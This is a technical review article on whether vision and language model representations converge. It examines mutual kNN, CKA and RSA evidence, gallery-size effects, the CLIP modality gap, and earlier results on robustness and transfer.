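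Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. The evidence that local distances differ is weak, because it comes from RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1, which may give even nearest neighbours too little weight to compare. At that bandwidth, most pairs of models showed no significant agreement after calibration. In DINOv2, the average cosine between one of these images and its nearest neighbour is 0.80. If the vectors have length 1, two images with that cosine are 0.63 apart, and RBF CKA gives the pair a weight of about two billionths, compared with 1 for an image paired with itself. RBF CKA did show significant agreement at a bandwidth of 0.5.

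Scores rose most clearly with capability when only the ten nearest neighbours were compared (k = 10). With k = 100, they levelled off among the larger models. This could mean that better models agree on finer details, but ten neighbours out of 1,024 are still the nearest 1%.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues) tested whether the agreement extends to finer distinctions. The study kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, or galleries. In a small gallery, an item's nearest neighbours may be unrelated to it because nothing closer is available. In the language model OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 in the small gallery and 0.76 among a million captions.

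Suppose two models share only categories, so that both sort the items into the same 14 equal groups but order the items within each group in unrelated ways. With 1,024 items, each group has about 73, and two random choices of ten from the same group overlap by about 0.14. With 15 million items, each group has more than a million, so the overlap is almost zero. If k is instead set to 1% of the gallery, the overlap stays at 0.14 however many items there are.

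| Items in the gallery | Imaginary models, k = n/100 | Imaginary models, k = 10 | DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.14 | 0.000009 | 0.008 |

The real models behaved much like the imaginary ones. As the gallery grew, their score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while their score at k = n/100 stayed stable. With a fixed k, the score measures finer agreement as the gallery grows, whereas scaling k with the gallery keeps the measure equally coarse.

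A larger gallery makes the test harder and should lower every score, so the drop between vision and language models has to be compared with the drop between models of the same modality. As the gallery grew to a million items, the scores of same-modality pairs fell by half at most. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the nearest neighbour of about 60% of the captions at every gallery size. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on the nearest neighbour fell to about a fiftieth of its initial value. The drop also appeared with other models, after a new search for the best layers at each gallery size, and with detailed captions of nearly 500 words each for a million images. Vision and language models therefore disagree about close neighbours far more than models of the same modality do.

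The result doesn't quite show that vision and language models share only coarse categories. To score 0.008 with 15 million items, the imaginary models would need to share about 12,000 categories, not 14. But a score of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 queries, and undetected duplicates could account for that. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicate images and captions, but report that most of the remaining matches in their examples were near-duplicates, such as crops shifted by a few pixels. Excluding near-duplicates from the count would show whether any fine agreement is left.

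The size of the gallery also affects whether better language models agree more with DINOv2. With a million items, they no longer did at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = n/100. This doesn't contradict what Gröger and colleagues measured, because their neighbourhoods covered between 1% and 10% of the items, which is local compared with CKA but coarse compared with ten neighbours out of a million. It does undermine the interpretation of their result as convergence on fine local structure.

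### Several captions for one picture

Both the Platonic argument and the Wikipedia test pair each image with one caption. In practice, many captions can suit one image, and many images can suit one caption. Koepke and colleagues tested these cases using generated data with 12 images per prompt and other data with 11 captions per photograph.

Adding images to each prompt lowered the mutual kNN score at k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding captions to each photograph lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. A simpler explanation than another collapse is that the two models' lists of nearest neighbours can hardly overlap, even if both are sensible. When each prompt has 12 images, an image's nearest neighbours are the other 11 made from the same prompt, which can fill all ten places on its list. The language model has only one copy of the prompt, so its ten places go to other prompts.

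CKA and RSA stayed almost constant on the same data, with CKA between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images grew. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of mutual kNN, not as evidence of a mismatch between the models' representations. The gallery experiment avoids this problem because each image in it still has one caption.

### Have newer language models kept to the trend?

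If language models converge with vision models as they improve, newer ones should score higher than those of 2024. Koepke and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of 19 language models from the original study, then checked how well it predicted the scores of 36 others, most of them newer. They measured the fit with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

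A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that the line predicts the scores worse than their own average does. The results depended on how they measured capability:

| Test of capability | R² for the 19 original models | R² for the 36 added models |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
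| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four tests, models stronger than any in the original study didn't have representations more similar to DINOv2's. Leaving out models with further training, such as instruction tuning, didn't change this. With calibrated RSA and CKA, the trend of stronger models being more similar to DINOv2 didn't hold on any of the six tests.

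A negative R² doesn't by itself show that agreement has stopped rising. Suppose three new models score 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16 while the line predicts 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19. R² is −12.5, although the scores rise exactly as steeply as predicted. Curves fitted to all 55 models without assuming a straight line are better evidence for a plateau, because they flatten over the range of the newer models for both RSA and CKA. The 55 models include Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS-20B, but none of the strongest models of 2026.

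### Do cleaner captions bring the trend back?

The plateau might come from Wikipedia's noisy captions and not from the models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports the same kind of comparison on several datasets. Herbst and colleagues took 21 language models, old and new, and correlated their MMLU accuracy with their mutual kNN scores against DINOv3:

| Images and captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
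|---|---|
| CC3M, short generated captions | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy captions | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, detailed human-written captions | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The correlation on DOCCI was the same after calibration. It remained even with heavily shortened captions, so caption length can't be the main reason for it. Herbst and colleagues think the correlation requires clean, visually informative captions. It also depends on the ability tested. On DOCCI, alignment correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on arithmetic, which has less to do with how things look.

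With only 21 models, the difference between the DOCCI and Wikipedia correlations is uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and from about 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia.

This result is weaker evidence against the plateau than it seems, because a curve that rises among the older models and then flattens also produces a positive correlation across all of them. Testing whether newer models continue the trend when the captions are good would require fitting the line to the original models on DOCCI and testing it on the newer ones. The DOCCI comparison also used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so it shows the revived trend only at the same coarse level as the original. We don't know whether the trend would appear among the ten nearest neighbors in a set of a million DOCCI-style captions.

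*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain how similar two representations are. If this is right, one would expect trends to vary between datasets, like the one that is strong on DOCCI and weak on CC3M.

### Longer captions and the ceiling on ImageNet

Better captions might also raise the similarity scores between vision and language models to the level of those between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash describe the photographs in ImageNet's validation set at lengths from under 15 words to more than 1,000. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling.

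Agreement rose as captions got longer, but leveled off at about 100 to 250 words. At that point, calibrated CKA between vision and language had reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling, and RSA only 51% to 58%. Details missing from the captions can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The test can't rule out that even very long captions omit something that vision models use, such as fine texture.

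CKA and RSA differ here because CKA depends mostly on the largest principal directions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest directions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding all the other directions lowered RSA to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. Between two vision models or two language models, adding them lowered RSA by at most 0.02. The smaller directions must therefore contain more than noise, since they are similar across models of the same kind.

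The neighbour agreement that Herbst and colleagues measured needed about 100 dimensions, so three directions do not account for everything that vision and language models share. The two results differ because a few directions can be enough to rank most distances, such as those between dogs and trucks, but more are needed to pick out the ten nearest neighbours of a particular dog.

The ImageNet results also contain a figure that doesn't fit the idea of shared categories and unshared details. Koepke and colleagues calculated RSA separately within each class, using only distances between photographs of the same kind of thing:

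| Distances compared | Vision-language RSA as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Between class averages | About 84% |
| Between photographs of the same class | 77% to 85% |
| Between all photographs | 51% to 58% |

The middle row is about as high as the first, though it should be the lowest if the models agreed on categories but not within them. The low score in the last row comes almost entirely from pairs of photographs from different classes, because with 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than 0.1% of pairs belong to the same class. The models seem to disagree most about whether, for example, a particular photograph of a dog is closer to a particular photograph of a truck or of a teapot. Huh and colleagues considered this kind of comparison unimportant when they chose mutual kNN.

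These are percentages of different ceilings, so they don't show that the models agree equally well in absolute terms. Two models can also order distances within a class similarly without having the same nearest neighbours. Still, the within-class result suggests that vision and language models share some detail, at least when the captions are long enough to describe it. The gallery experiment shows that this shared detail is too little to produce the same close neighbours among millions of items.

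### Is the remaining gap permanent?

Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the original hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements, but neither Isola nor Huh appears to have published a reply by early December 2026. Their 2024 paper contains a partial answer, since it limits full convergence to inputs with enough information and models with enough capacity. On that reading, a low score today does not refute the hypothesis. The plateaus are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts that agreement will keep rising with scale until it reaches the cap.

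Two papers from October 2026 explain the cap differently. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that the data is the cause. They expect the misalignment to persist no matter how large the models or how complex the map. Li and colleagues' rotation doesn't contradict this, because a map can place most images near the right kind of word without aligning the two spaces exactly.

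*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers more support for a shared geometry. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to predict the representation of one part or view of an input from another. The paper proves that a vision JEPA and a text JEPA learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if two conditions hold. Both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the pairs of views used in training must relate the same states of it. Ordinary text meets the second condition only partly, which could explain why language models match vision models imperfectly and improve mostly through scale.

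The experiments suggest that the choice of training text matters more than model size for alignment with vision models. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, reached an alignment score of 0.184 with vision models. Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than 600 times as many parameters, reached 0.154. But people wrote those texts to accompany images, so the small model's training data was already selected for visual content. The result is therefore good evidence that suitable text raises alignment, but weaker evidence that language models will converge with vision models whatever text they are trained on.

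## Do vision-language models lie between vision and language models?

A text model that learns from writing about images ends up closer to vision models, but Devillers and colleagues saw no sign in 2021 that an image encoder that learns from captions ends up closer to language models. On their t-SNE plot, the ordinary and stylised classifiers form one cluster and the adversarially trained classifiers form another. The vision-language models lie further out in the same direction, while the text-input networks lie in a different one. Directions on a t-SNE plot have no meaning, so this layout can't settle the question, but correlations between RDMs can once we know what values to expect.

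### What "between" looks like in numbers

Take a visual RDM and a linguistic RDM that correlate at r, and scale both so that their distances have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An equal blend is the average of the two, distance by distance. Its variance is (1 + r)/2, and so is its covariance with either RDM, which gives a correlation with each of

√((1 + r)/2)

If the vision and language RDMs have a correlation of 0.2, the RDM of a model exactly midway between them has a correlation of 0.77 with each, so it is much more similar to both than they are to each other.

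A real network would hardly be a pure blend. If half the variance in its RDM comes from structure that neither of the other two contains, both correlations shrink by a factor of √½, to 0.55. The blend may also be uneven. These are some of the possibilities when r is 0.2:

| What the model's RDM consists of | Correlation with visual RDM | Correlation with linguistic RDM |
|---|---|---|
| Equal blend | 0.77 | 0.77 |
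| Equal blend, plus half its own | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Three parts visual, one part linguistic | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Three to one, plus half its own | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Visual only, plus half its own | 0.71 | 0.14 |

A plot can easily fail to show that the model in the second row is a blend. If two RDMs have correlation c and are both scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between them is √(2(1 − c)). The visual and linguistic RDMs are then 1.26 apart, and the blended model is 0.95 from each, so the three form a nearly equilateral triangle. Even a perfectly accurate plot would put the blended model at the third corner of this triangle, and t-SNE could push it further out.

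A vision-language model can therefore be far from both vision-only networks and language models, as Devillers and colleagues found, and still be a blend of the two with enough structure of its own. A fairer test is whether it is closer to language models than vision-only networks are, and closer to vision-only networks than language models are.

### Noise can look like distance

RDM's *reliability* is the correlation between two independent measurements of it, for example from two sets of photographs of the same classes. Unreliable RDMs correlate less than they should:

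observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

This matters for the 2021 study because its image networks had many photographs per class and its language models had one sentence. The wording "a photo of x." was an arbitrary choice, and another sentence would have given somewhat different distances. The study doesn't report how different, so 0.4 is only an illustration. But suppose it is right, that the image networks' reliability is 0.9, and that a vision-language model really is an equal blend:

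| Pair | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and vision-language | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Vision-language and language | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Vision and language | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A model at the exact midpoint now looks mostly visual, and the language model looks far from all the others. Using more sentences would reduce this distortion. If the errors are independent, averaging the RDMs from m sentences raises their reliability from ρ to mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Ten sentences would raise the reliability from 0.4 to 0.87 and the middle correlation in the table from 0.46 to 0.69.

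Some evidence suggests that wording adds this kind of noise. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) fitted linear regressions to predict a language model's vectors for captions from DINOv2's vectors for 1,000 photographs, and the reverse. Predictions of language from vision improved as they averaged the vectors of more captions per photograph, up to about ten. Averaging didn't help when they paired photographs with the wrong captions, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from extra information, since five people describe a picture more fully than one. But each photograph had only five human captions, and the rest were machine-written paraphrases, which add little information about the picture.

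Noise in a language model's RDM lowers its correlation with every image network by the same factor. The noise can therefore push the model outwards on a plot, but it shouldn't change which image network is closest to the model, apart from sampling error.

### Regressing CLIP's RDM on both kinds of model

The most direct test is to predict CLIP's distances from a visual and a linguistic RDM together:

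CLIPᵢⱼ = a + b·Vᵢⱼ + c·Lᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

If c is close to zero, the linguistic RDM contributes nothing that the visual RDM doesn't already explain. If b and c are both clearly positive, CLIP's RDM is partly a blend. The remainder e contains CLIP's own structure and noise. The share of variance that the two predictors explain depends only on three correlations:

R² = (r_V² + r_L² − 2·r_V·r_L·r) / (1 − r²)

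Here r_V and r_L are CLIP's correlations with the visual and linguistic RDMs, and r is the correlation between those two.

No published study appears to have run this regression with CLIP's RDM as the outcome. But Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues (2024), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Visual and Semantic Information*, report the three correlations it requires. For 20 famous faces, their visual model was VGG-16, an older convolutional network that they had trained to recognise those people. Their language model, SGPT, received the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article, and CLIP received the photographs. They did the same for 20 objects, with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The last three rows of this table follow from the formula:

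| | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with visual RDM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| CLIP with linguistic RDM | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Visual with linguistic RDM | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Variance of CLIP's RDM explained by both | 47% | 35% |
| Part that only the visual RDM explains | 20% | 27% |
| Part that only the linguistic RDM explains | 23% | 4% |

For faces, CLIP looks almost exactly like an equal blend of vision and language in which slightly more than half the variance is unique to CLIP. Such a blend would correlate at 0.51 with each RDM. For objects, CLIP is mostly visual. It may also have a small linguistic part, but a sample of 20 is too small to establish this firmly.

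The faces result may come from the broad division between politicians and entertainers. The sample had nine politicians and 11 entertainers, and both CLIP and SGPT grouped them by occupation, while VGG-16 did not. CLIP may have learned who these people are from captions, or it may have responded to visible signs of occupation, such as clothing. For the objects, Shoham and colleagues chose a set whose visual and linguistic RDMs had little in common, which makes the visual and linguistic contributions easier to separate but the sample less typical.

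Some of the unexplained half of CLIP's RDM is meaningful, because it helps predict human judgments. When people rated how similar the famous faces looked, VGG-16's RDM explained 35% of the variation in the average ratings, and adding CLIP's raised this to 51%. CLIP's RDM still correlated with the ratings after controlling for both VGG-16 and SGPT. It also predicted ratings of unfamiliar faces better than VGG-16's did (0.31 against 0.23), although neither network had information about who those people were.

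Shoham and colleagues suggest that learning with language changes the visual features themselves, but CLIP may just be a stronger vision network than VGG-16. A convincing regression would therefore include several strong vision-only RDMs as predictors, because any visual structure missing from the predictors will seem unique to CLIP.

The CLIP and DINO networks that Liu and colleagues trained on the same ten million images would suit this test well. If the linguistic coefficient were clearly larger for CLIP than for DINO, the captions would be the likely reason. The linguistic RDM should come from many sentences, because noise in a predictor shrinks its coefficient. In the example with a reliability of 0.4, an equal blend of vision and language would get coefficients of 0.65 for vision and 0.39 for language.

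The regression is also hard to interpret when its predictors overlap. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports a similar regression that predicts brain scans from people's visual and linguistic similarity judgments. Most of the variance explained was shared between the two kinds of judgment, and their separate contributions were too small to be significant after correction for multiple tests. A regression can't assign shared variance to either predictor, so a CLIP study with strongly overlapping RDMs could also be inconclusive.

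### CLIP's image encoder is closer to language models than other vision models are

Using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoders shared more neighbours with language models than image classifiers, MAE or DINOv2 did. We would expect this if learning from captions makes a vision model's representations more like those of language models.

CLIP also learned from more images than the other models, which could have raised its agreement with language models. But that agreement fell after further training on ImageNet classification. The retrained encoders had learned from all of CLIP's images and more, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The new task, or the narrower range of ImageNet's photographs, must have undone part of what CLIP had learned from captions.

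Another experiment varied the language signal but started from the same encoder. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) describes multimodal models in which a SigLIP 2 image encoder feeds a language model and both train together. The researchers paired this encoder with language models of three sizes, then compared the trained encoders with five reference language models. Encoders trained with a larger language model had representations more similar to those of the reference models. Similarity was also higher after training on preferred and rejected answers than after training to imitate example answers.

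Training on category labels has a less regular effect. Among vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet-1k, He and colleagues found that an AugReg classifier matched language models better than the self-supervised DINO did. But it also matched them better than DeiT, another classifier, and an AugReg classifier trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did. Other details of training may therefore matter as much as whether a network is trained with labels.

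Together, these results count against the 2021 conclusion, at least for CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is closer to language models than other vision models are, and presumably still much closer to vision models than a language model is, so in that relative sense it lies between them. The evidence comes from captions and nearest neighbours rather than class names and RDMs, and it doesn't cover VirTex, ICMLM or TSM, the other three vision-language models in the 2021 study.

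### Do a vision-language model's two encoders agree?

The 2021 tree grouped CLIP's text encoder with BERT and GPT-2, far from CLIP's image encoder, even though CLIP's training pulls matching images and texts together and so might be expected to give the two encoders nearly the same geometry. The different inputs and distance formulas may explain part of this separation, but later comparisons also found only moderate agreement.

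*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* gives the mutual kNN scores for 1,024 images and captions from COCO and DOCCI:

| Model's own image and text vectors | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.407 | 0.445 |

Herbst and colleagues found that some pairs of separately trained models scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. These pairs combined DINOv2 or DINOv3 with a text-embedding model, either Qwen3-Embedding-8B or NV-Embed-v2. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored higher than these pairs, which suggests that joint training can still produce closer agreement than separate training.

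The separate models had two possible advantages. First, their scores come from their best pair of layers, whereas the vision-language models' scores in the table come from final layers. But choosing the best layers for the vision-language models would have added at most 0.016. Second, CLIP and SigLIP 2 accept only 77 and 64 tokens of text, so Herbst and colleagues had to split DOCCI's long captions into pieces and average the vectors. This can't be the main reason for the order of the scores either, because the order was the same on COCO and on shortened DOCCI captions.

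The result also holds under CKA, which doesn't count neighbours. Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, used CKA on 5,000 COCO images and their captions. DINOv2 and the text encoder All-Roberta-large scored 0.72, and some separately trained pairs scored about as high as CLIP's two encoders. Shuffling all the captions lowered the 0.72 to 0.01, so wide layers don't explain the high score. All-Roberta-large had learned to place sentences with related meanings close together, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary language model in this comparison.

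Moderate agreement is less surprising given that CLIP's loss compares images with texts, but never one image with another or one text with another. An image only has to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Mutual kNN, CKA and RSA instead measure whether two images are about as close to each other as their captions are. CLIP can therefore be good at finding the right caption even when the distances between images differ from the distances between their captions.

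A plot of models could also place CLIP's encoders quite differently depending on whether the vectors come from before or after the projection, the final linear map from each encoder into the shared space. Maniparambil and colleagues tried to restore the correct order of shuffled captions by finding the order that gave the highest CKA, with the help of some known pairs. They matched 28% of the captions correctly using CLIP's layers before the projections, and 79% using the vectors after them. With the last layers of DINOv2 and All-Roberta-large, they matched 67%.

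### The modality gap

Because CLIP's image and text vectors share a space, a plot of inputs can include both. Such plots usually show one cloud of images and another of texts. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits Liang and colleagues with identifying this *modality gap* in 2022. One common measure, which *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses, is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

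gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ g(tᵢ) ‖

Here f(xᵢ) is the vector for image i and g(tᵢ) is the vector for its text.

Two encoders can form separate clouds even when they organise the world in the same way, because one set of vectors may be a shifted copy of the other. Suppose an image encoder gives Model A's vectors from the earlier example a third coordinate of 0: cat (0, 0, 0), dog (0, 3, 0), car (4, 0, 0) and truck (4, 3, 0). A text encoder gives the four words the same first two coordinates but a third coordinate of 10. Every image is then 10 units from its own word and 3 from the nearest other image, so a plot of the eight vectors shows two clouds. But the two RDMs are identical. The nearest word to each image is still the right one, because the other words are at least √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 units away.

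The gap can also be zero and the RDMs identical when every word is in the wrong place. If we keep the words in the same plane as the images but rotate them half a turn around the centre of the rectangle, "cat" lands on the picture of the truck and "dog" on the picture of the car.

| Position of the words | Modality gap | Correlation of RDMs | Images nearest to their own word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 10 | 10 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
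| Half turn around the centre | 0 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| "Dog" and "car" swapped | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 |

The gap, the similarity of the two geometries and the matching of individual pairs are thus separate properties. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the embeddings match. The gap doesn't affect a plot that compares models by RDMs, CKA or mutual kNN, since moving all the text vectors by the same amount doesn't change the distances among them. It therefore can't explain the moderate scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2 in Herbst and colleagues' comparison.

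CLIP scales all its vectors to length 1, but its image and text vectors can still be shifted copies of each other. Suppose each image vector consists of a content part of length 0.8 and one extra coordinate of 0.6, and the matching text vector has the same content part and an extra coordinate of −0.6. A matching image and text then have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, while two images with unrelated content (content parts at right angles) have a cosine of 0.36. Each image is therefore closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption, but it is still much closer to its own caption than to an unrelated caption, for which the cosine is −0.36.

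This example also shows why training can leave a gap open. For image i, CLIP's loss is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is a *temperature* that CLIP learns along with its weights. In the example, the gap subtracts 0.36 from every image-text cosine. That constant cancels from the fraction, much as a constant added to all squared distances cancels in t-SNE. The gap also multiplies the rest of each cosine by 0.64, but a lower temperature makes up for that. The loss can therefore be exactly the same with the gap as without it.

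This doesn't explain how the gap arises, and researchers disagree about that:

- **Random starting weights.** Two untrained encoders place their outputs in different narrow cones of the space. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Liang and colleagues argued that the contrastive loss then preserves this separation.
- **The loss itself.** *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments in which neither the starting weights nor differences between the two kinds of data accounted for the gap. Other work attributes it to local minima, in which images match the right texts but remain far from them.
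- **Mismatched pairs and temperature.** *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites an analysis of training dynamics that identifies wrongly paired data and the learned temperature as key contributors.
- **Missing information.** Captions leave out much of what images show, and one group has proposed that this imbalance creates the gap.

These causes could act together. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* concludes that researchers still lack a mechanistic understanding.

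The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of how well a model performs. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while accuracy on new classification tasks rose and fell. The analysis cited in *ViCLIP-OT* found that closing the gap helped image-text retrieval but had little connection with image classification. Some attempts to narrow the gap after training, by shifting one cloud of points or deleting the dimensions that contribute most to the gap, made models worse at their tasks. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that neither the effects of the gap nor the remedies for it are the same across all tasks.

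### Two clouds inside one image encoder

A similar separation can appear within a single encoder. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) gave image encoders photographs of objects and pictures of the objects' written names. Their t-SNE plots compare CLIP and DINO models with about a billion parameters each. In CLIP, photographs and names of the same object come together in the deepest layers, while in DINO they stay apart at every depth.

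Karki and colleagues also trained a classifier on the photographs and tested it on the written names, then did the reverse. In CLIP, recognition of photographs began to rise steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of written names at about 60%. Transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90%. In DINO and MAE, transfer stayed near chance throughout.

DINO's failure on the transfer test doesn't by itself show that it arranges words and objects differently, because the test could also fail if one arrangement were a shifted copy of the other. Moving every vector by the same amount adds a different constant to each class's score, which can make the classifier keep choosing the same few classes. DINO was also near chance when Karki and colleagues searched for matches by cosine similarity, without a classifier, but a shift can change cosine rankings too.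 Correlating DINO's RDM for the photographs with its RDM for the written names would be a better test, because shifts don't affect it.

CLIP's success is easier to interpret because Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with both the correct word and a similarly spelled one, such as "horse" and "house". In the deepest layers, CLIP increasingly favoured the correct word, so it was responding to more than the shapes of the letters. DINO and MAE showed no such preference.

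Captions may not be the only way to learn such links. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, which had also trained on more data, showed measurable transfer between photographs and words. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that the two largest DINOv3 models grouped pictures of words by meaning about as well as a small CLIP model. Web photographs often contain signs, labels and packaging, so a large enough vision model may learn some of the structure of language from them.

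## Does closeness on a plot predict how models behave?

In an early test, the 2021 study found that the vision-language models' position on a t-SNE plot did not predict their resistance to adversarial attacks, though one might expect networks that arrange the same images alike to make similar mistakes and learn new tasks about equally well. On the plot, these models lay in the same direction from the ordinary classifiers as the adversarially trained networks, only further out. Devillers and colleagues noted that this might suggest a shared resistance to adversarial attacks, but when they attacked the networks, they found that the vision-language models did not share it.

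### Attacks on the 2021 networks

Devillers and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which starts from a small random change and repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the network's error:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·gₜ)

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, gₜ is the direction that raises the error fastest, and α is the step size. If a step takes the image more than a distance ε from the original, Π moves it back to the nearest image within that limit. Some attacks were designed to cause any misclassification, and others to produce a particular wrong class.

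The attacks ran for 100 steps on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. The adversarially trained networks are robust by design. CLIP and VirTex, the two vision-language models in this test, were less robust than the standard ResNet-50, BiT-M and SIN-IN. Neither CLIP nor VirTex has its own ImageNet classifier, so the choice of added classifier may explain part of the difference. Still, the attacks showed no sign of the robustness that the plot seemed to suggest.

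The RDMs behind the plot were unlikely to show how robust a network is, because they contain distances between class averages of unaltered photographs. Robustness depends on how far a network's vector moves when the pixels change slightly. Two networks could produce matching vectors for every photograph in the probe set and still respond differently to altered copies.

The tree from the same study does not predict robustness any better, because it groups the adversarially trained networks closely with the standard ResNet-50.

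### Learning new categories

Devillers and colleagues also tested the twelve image networks on six datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing, bird species, and the small photographs of objects in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Test | Procedure | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | Average the vectors of 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class and compare new images with the averages | BiT-M |
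| Clustering | Group images by cosine similarity without labels, then match the groups to classes | BiT-M |
| Transfer | Train a linear classifier on the network's vectors | BiT-M |

The vision-language models did worse on average in all three tests, though CLIP did better than the other three. BiT-M did best overall, but its position on the t-SNE plot did not predict this, because it shares a cluster with the standard ResNet-50 and the networks trained on stylised images.

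Devillers and colleagues inferred that existing ways of learning from text did not improve generalisation, and that the amount of training data might matter more. Their suggested explanation is that CLIP's objective rewards agreement between images and captions but doesn't require the image encoder to keep visual information that captions leave out and new visual tasks may need.

The results fit this explanation, but there are simpler ones too. VirTex and ICMLM were trained on very few images. BiT-M's training labels included the bird species in the test, so its large lead on birds is unsurprising. Devillers and colleagues also used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP to keep the architectures comparable, although CLIP's vision transformers can perform better.

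These results therefore describe particular networks from 2021, not learning from text in general. Liu and colleagues later trained CLIP and DINO on the same images and found that captions helped with some distinctions, such as those between car models, but not with others. An average over six datasets can hide these differences.

Devillers and colleagues predicted that adding an image-only task to the training objective could improve visual generalisation. SLIP, which is trained with such a task, predicted beauty ratings better than CLIP did, although this is not the kind of generalisation they had tested.

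### Using visual vectors to learn words

If captions had given a vision network some of the structure of language, its vectors might help a language model. To test this, Devillers and colleagues used Skip-Gram, a method that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. For each of 824 words, such as "shark", they averaged a vision network's vectors for the matching ImageNet photographs, reduced the average to 300 dimensions, and used the result as the word's fixed vector. They then trained Skip-Gram on Wikipedia to learn vectors for the other words in a 20,456-word vocabulary.

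One test used analogies, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give a vector near "queen". Another compared the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of word pairs. Skip-Gram with no fixed vectors did best overall. Among the versions with fixed vectors, a vision-only network did best on both meaning-based and word-form analogies. On word pairs, BiT-M did as well as CLIP and TSM.

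The six best networks on word pairs were TSM, CLIP, BiT-M and the three adversarially trained networks, which had the largest training sets if altered copies of images count. The plot would not have predicted this group either, since BiT-M comes from a different cluster and VirTex and ICMLM are not in the group.

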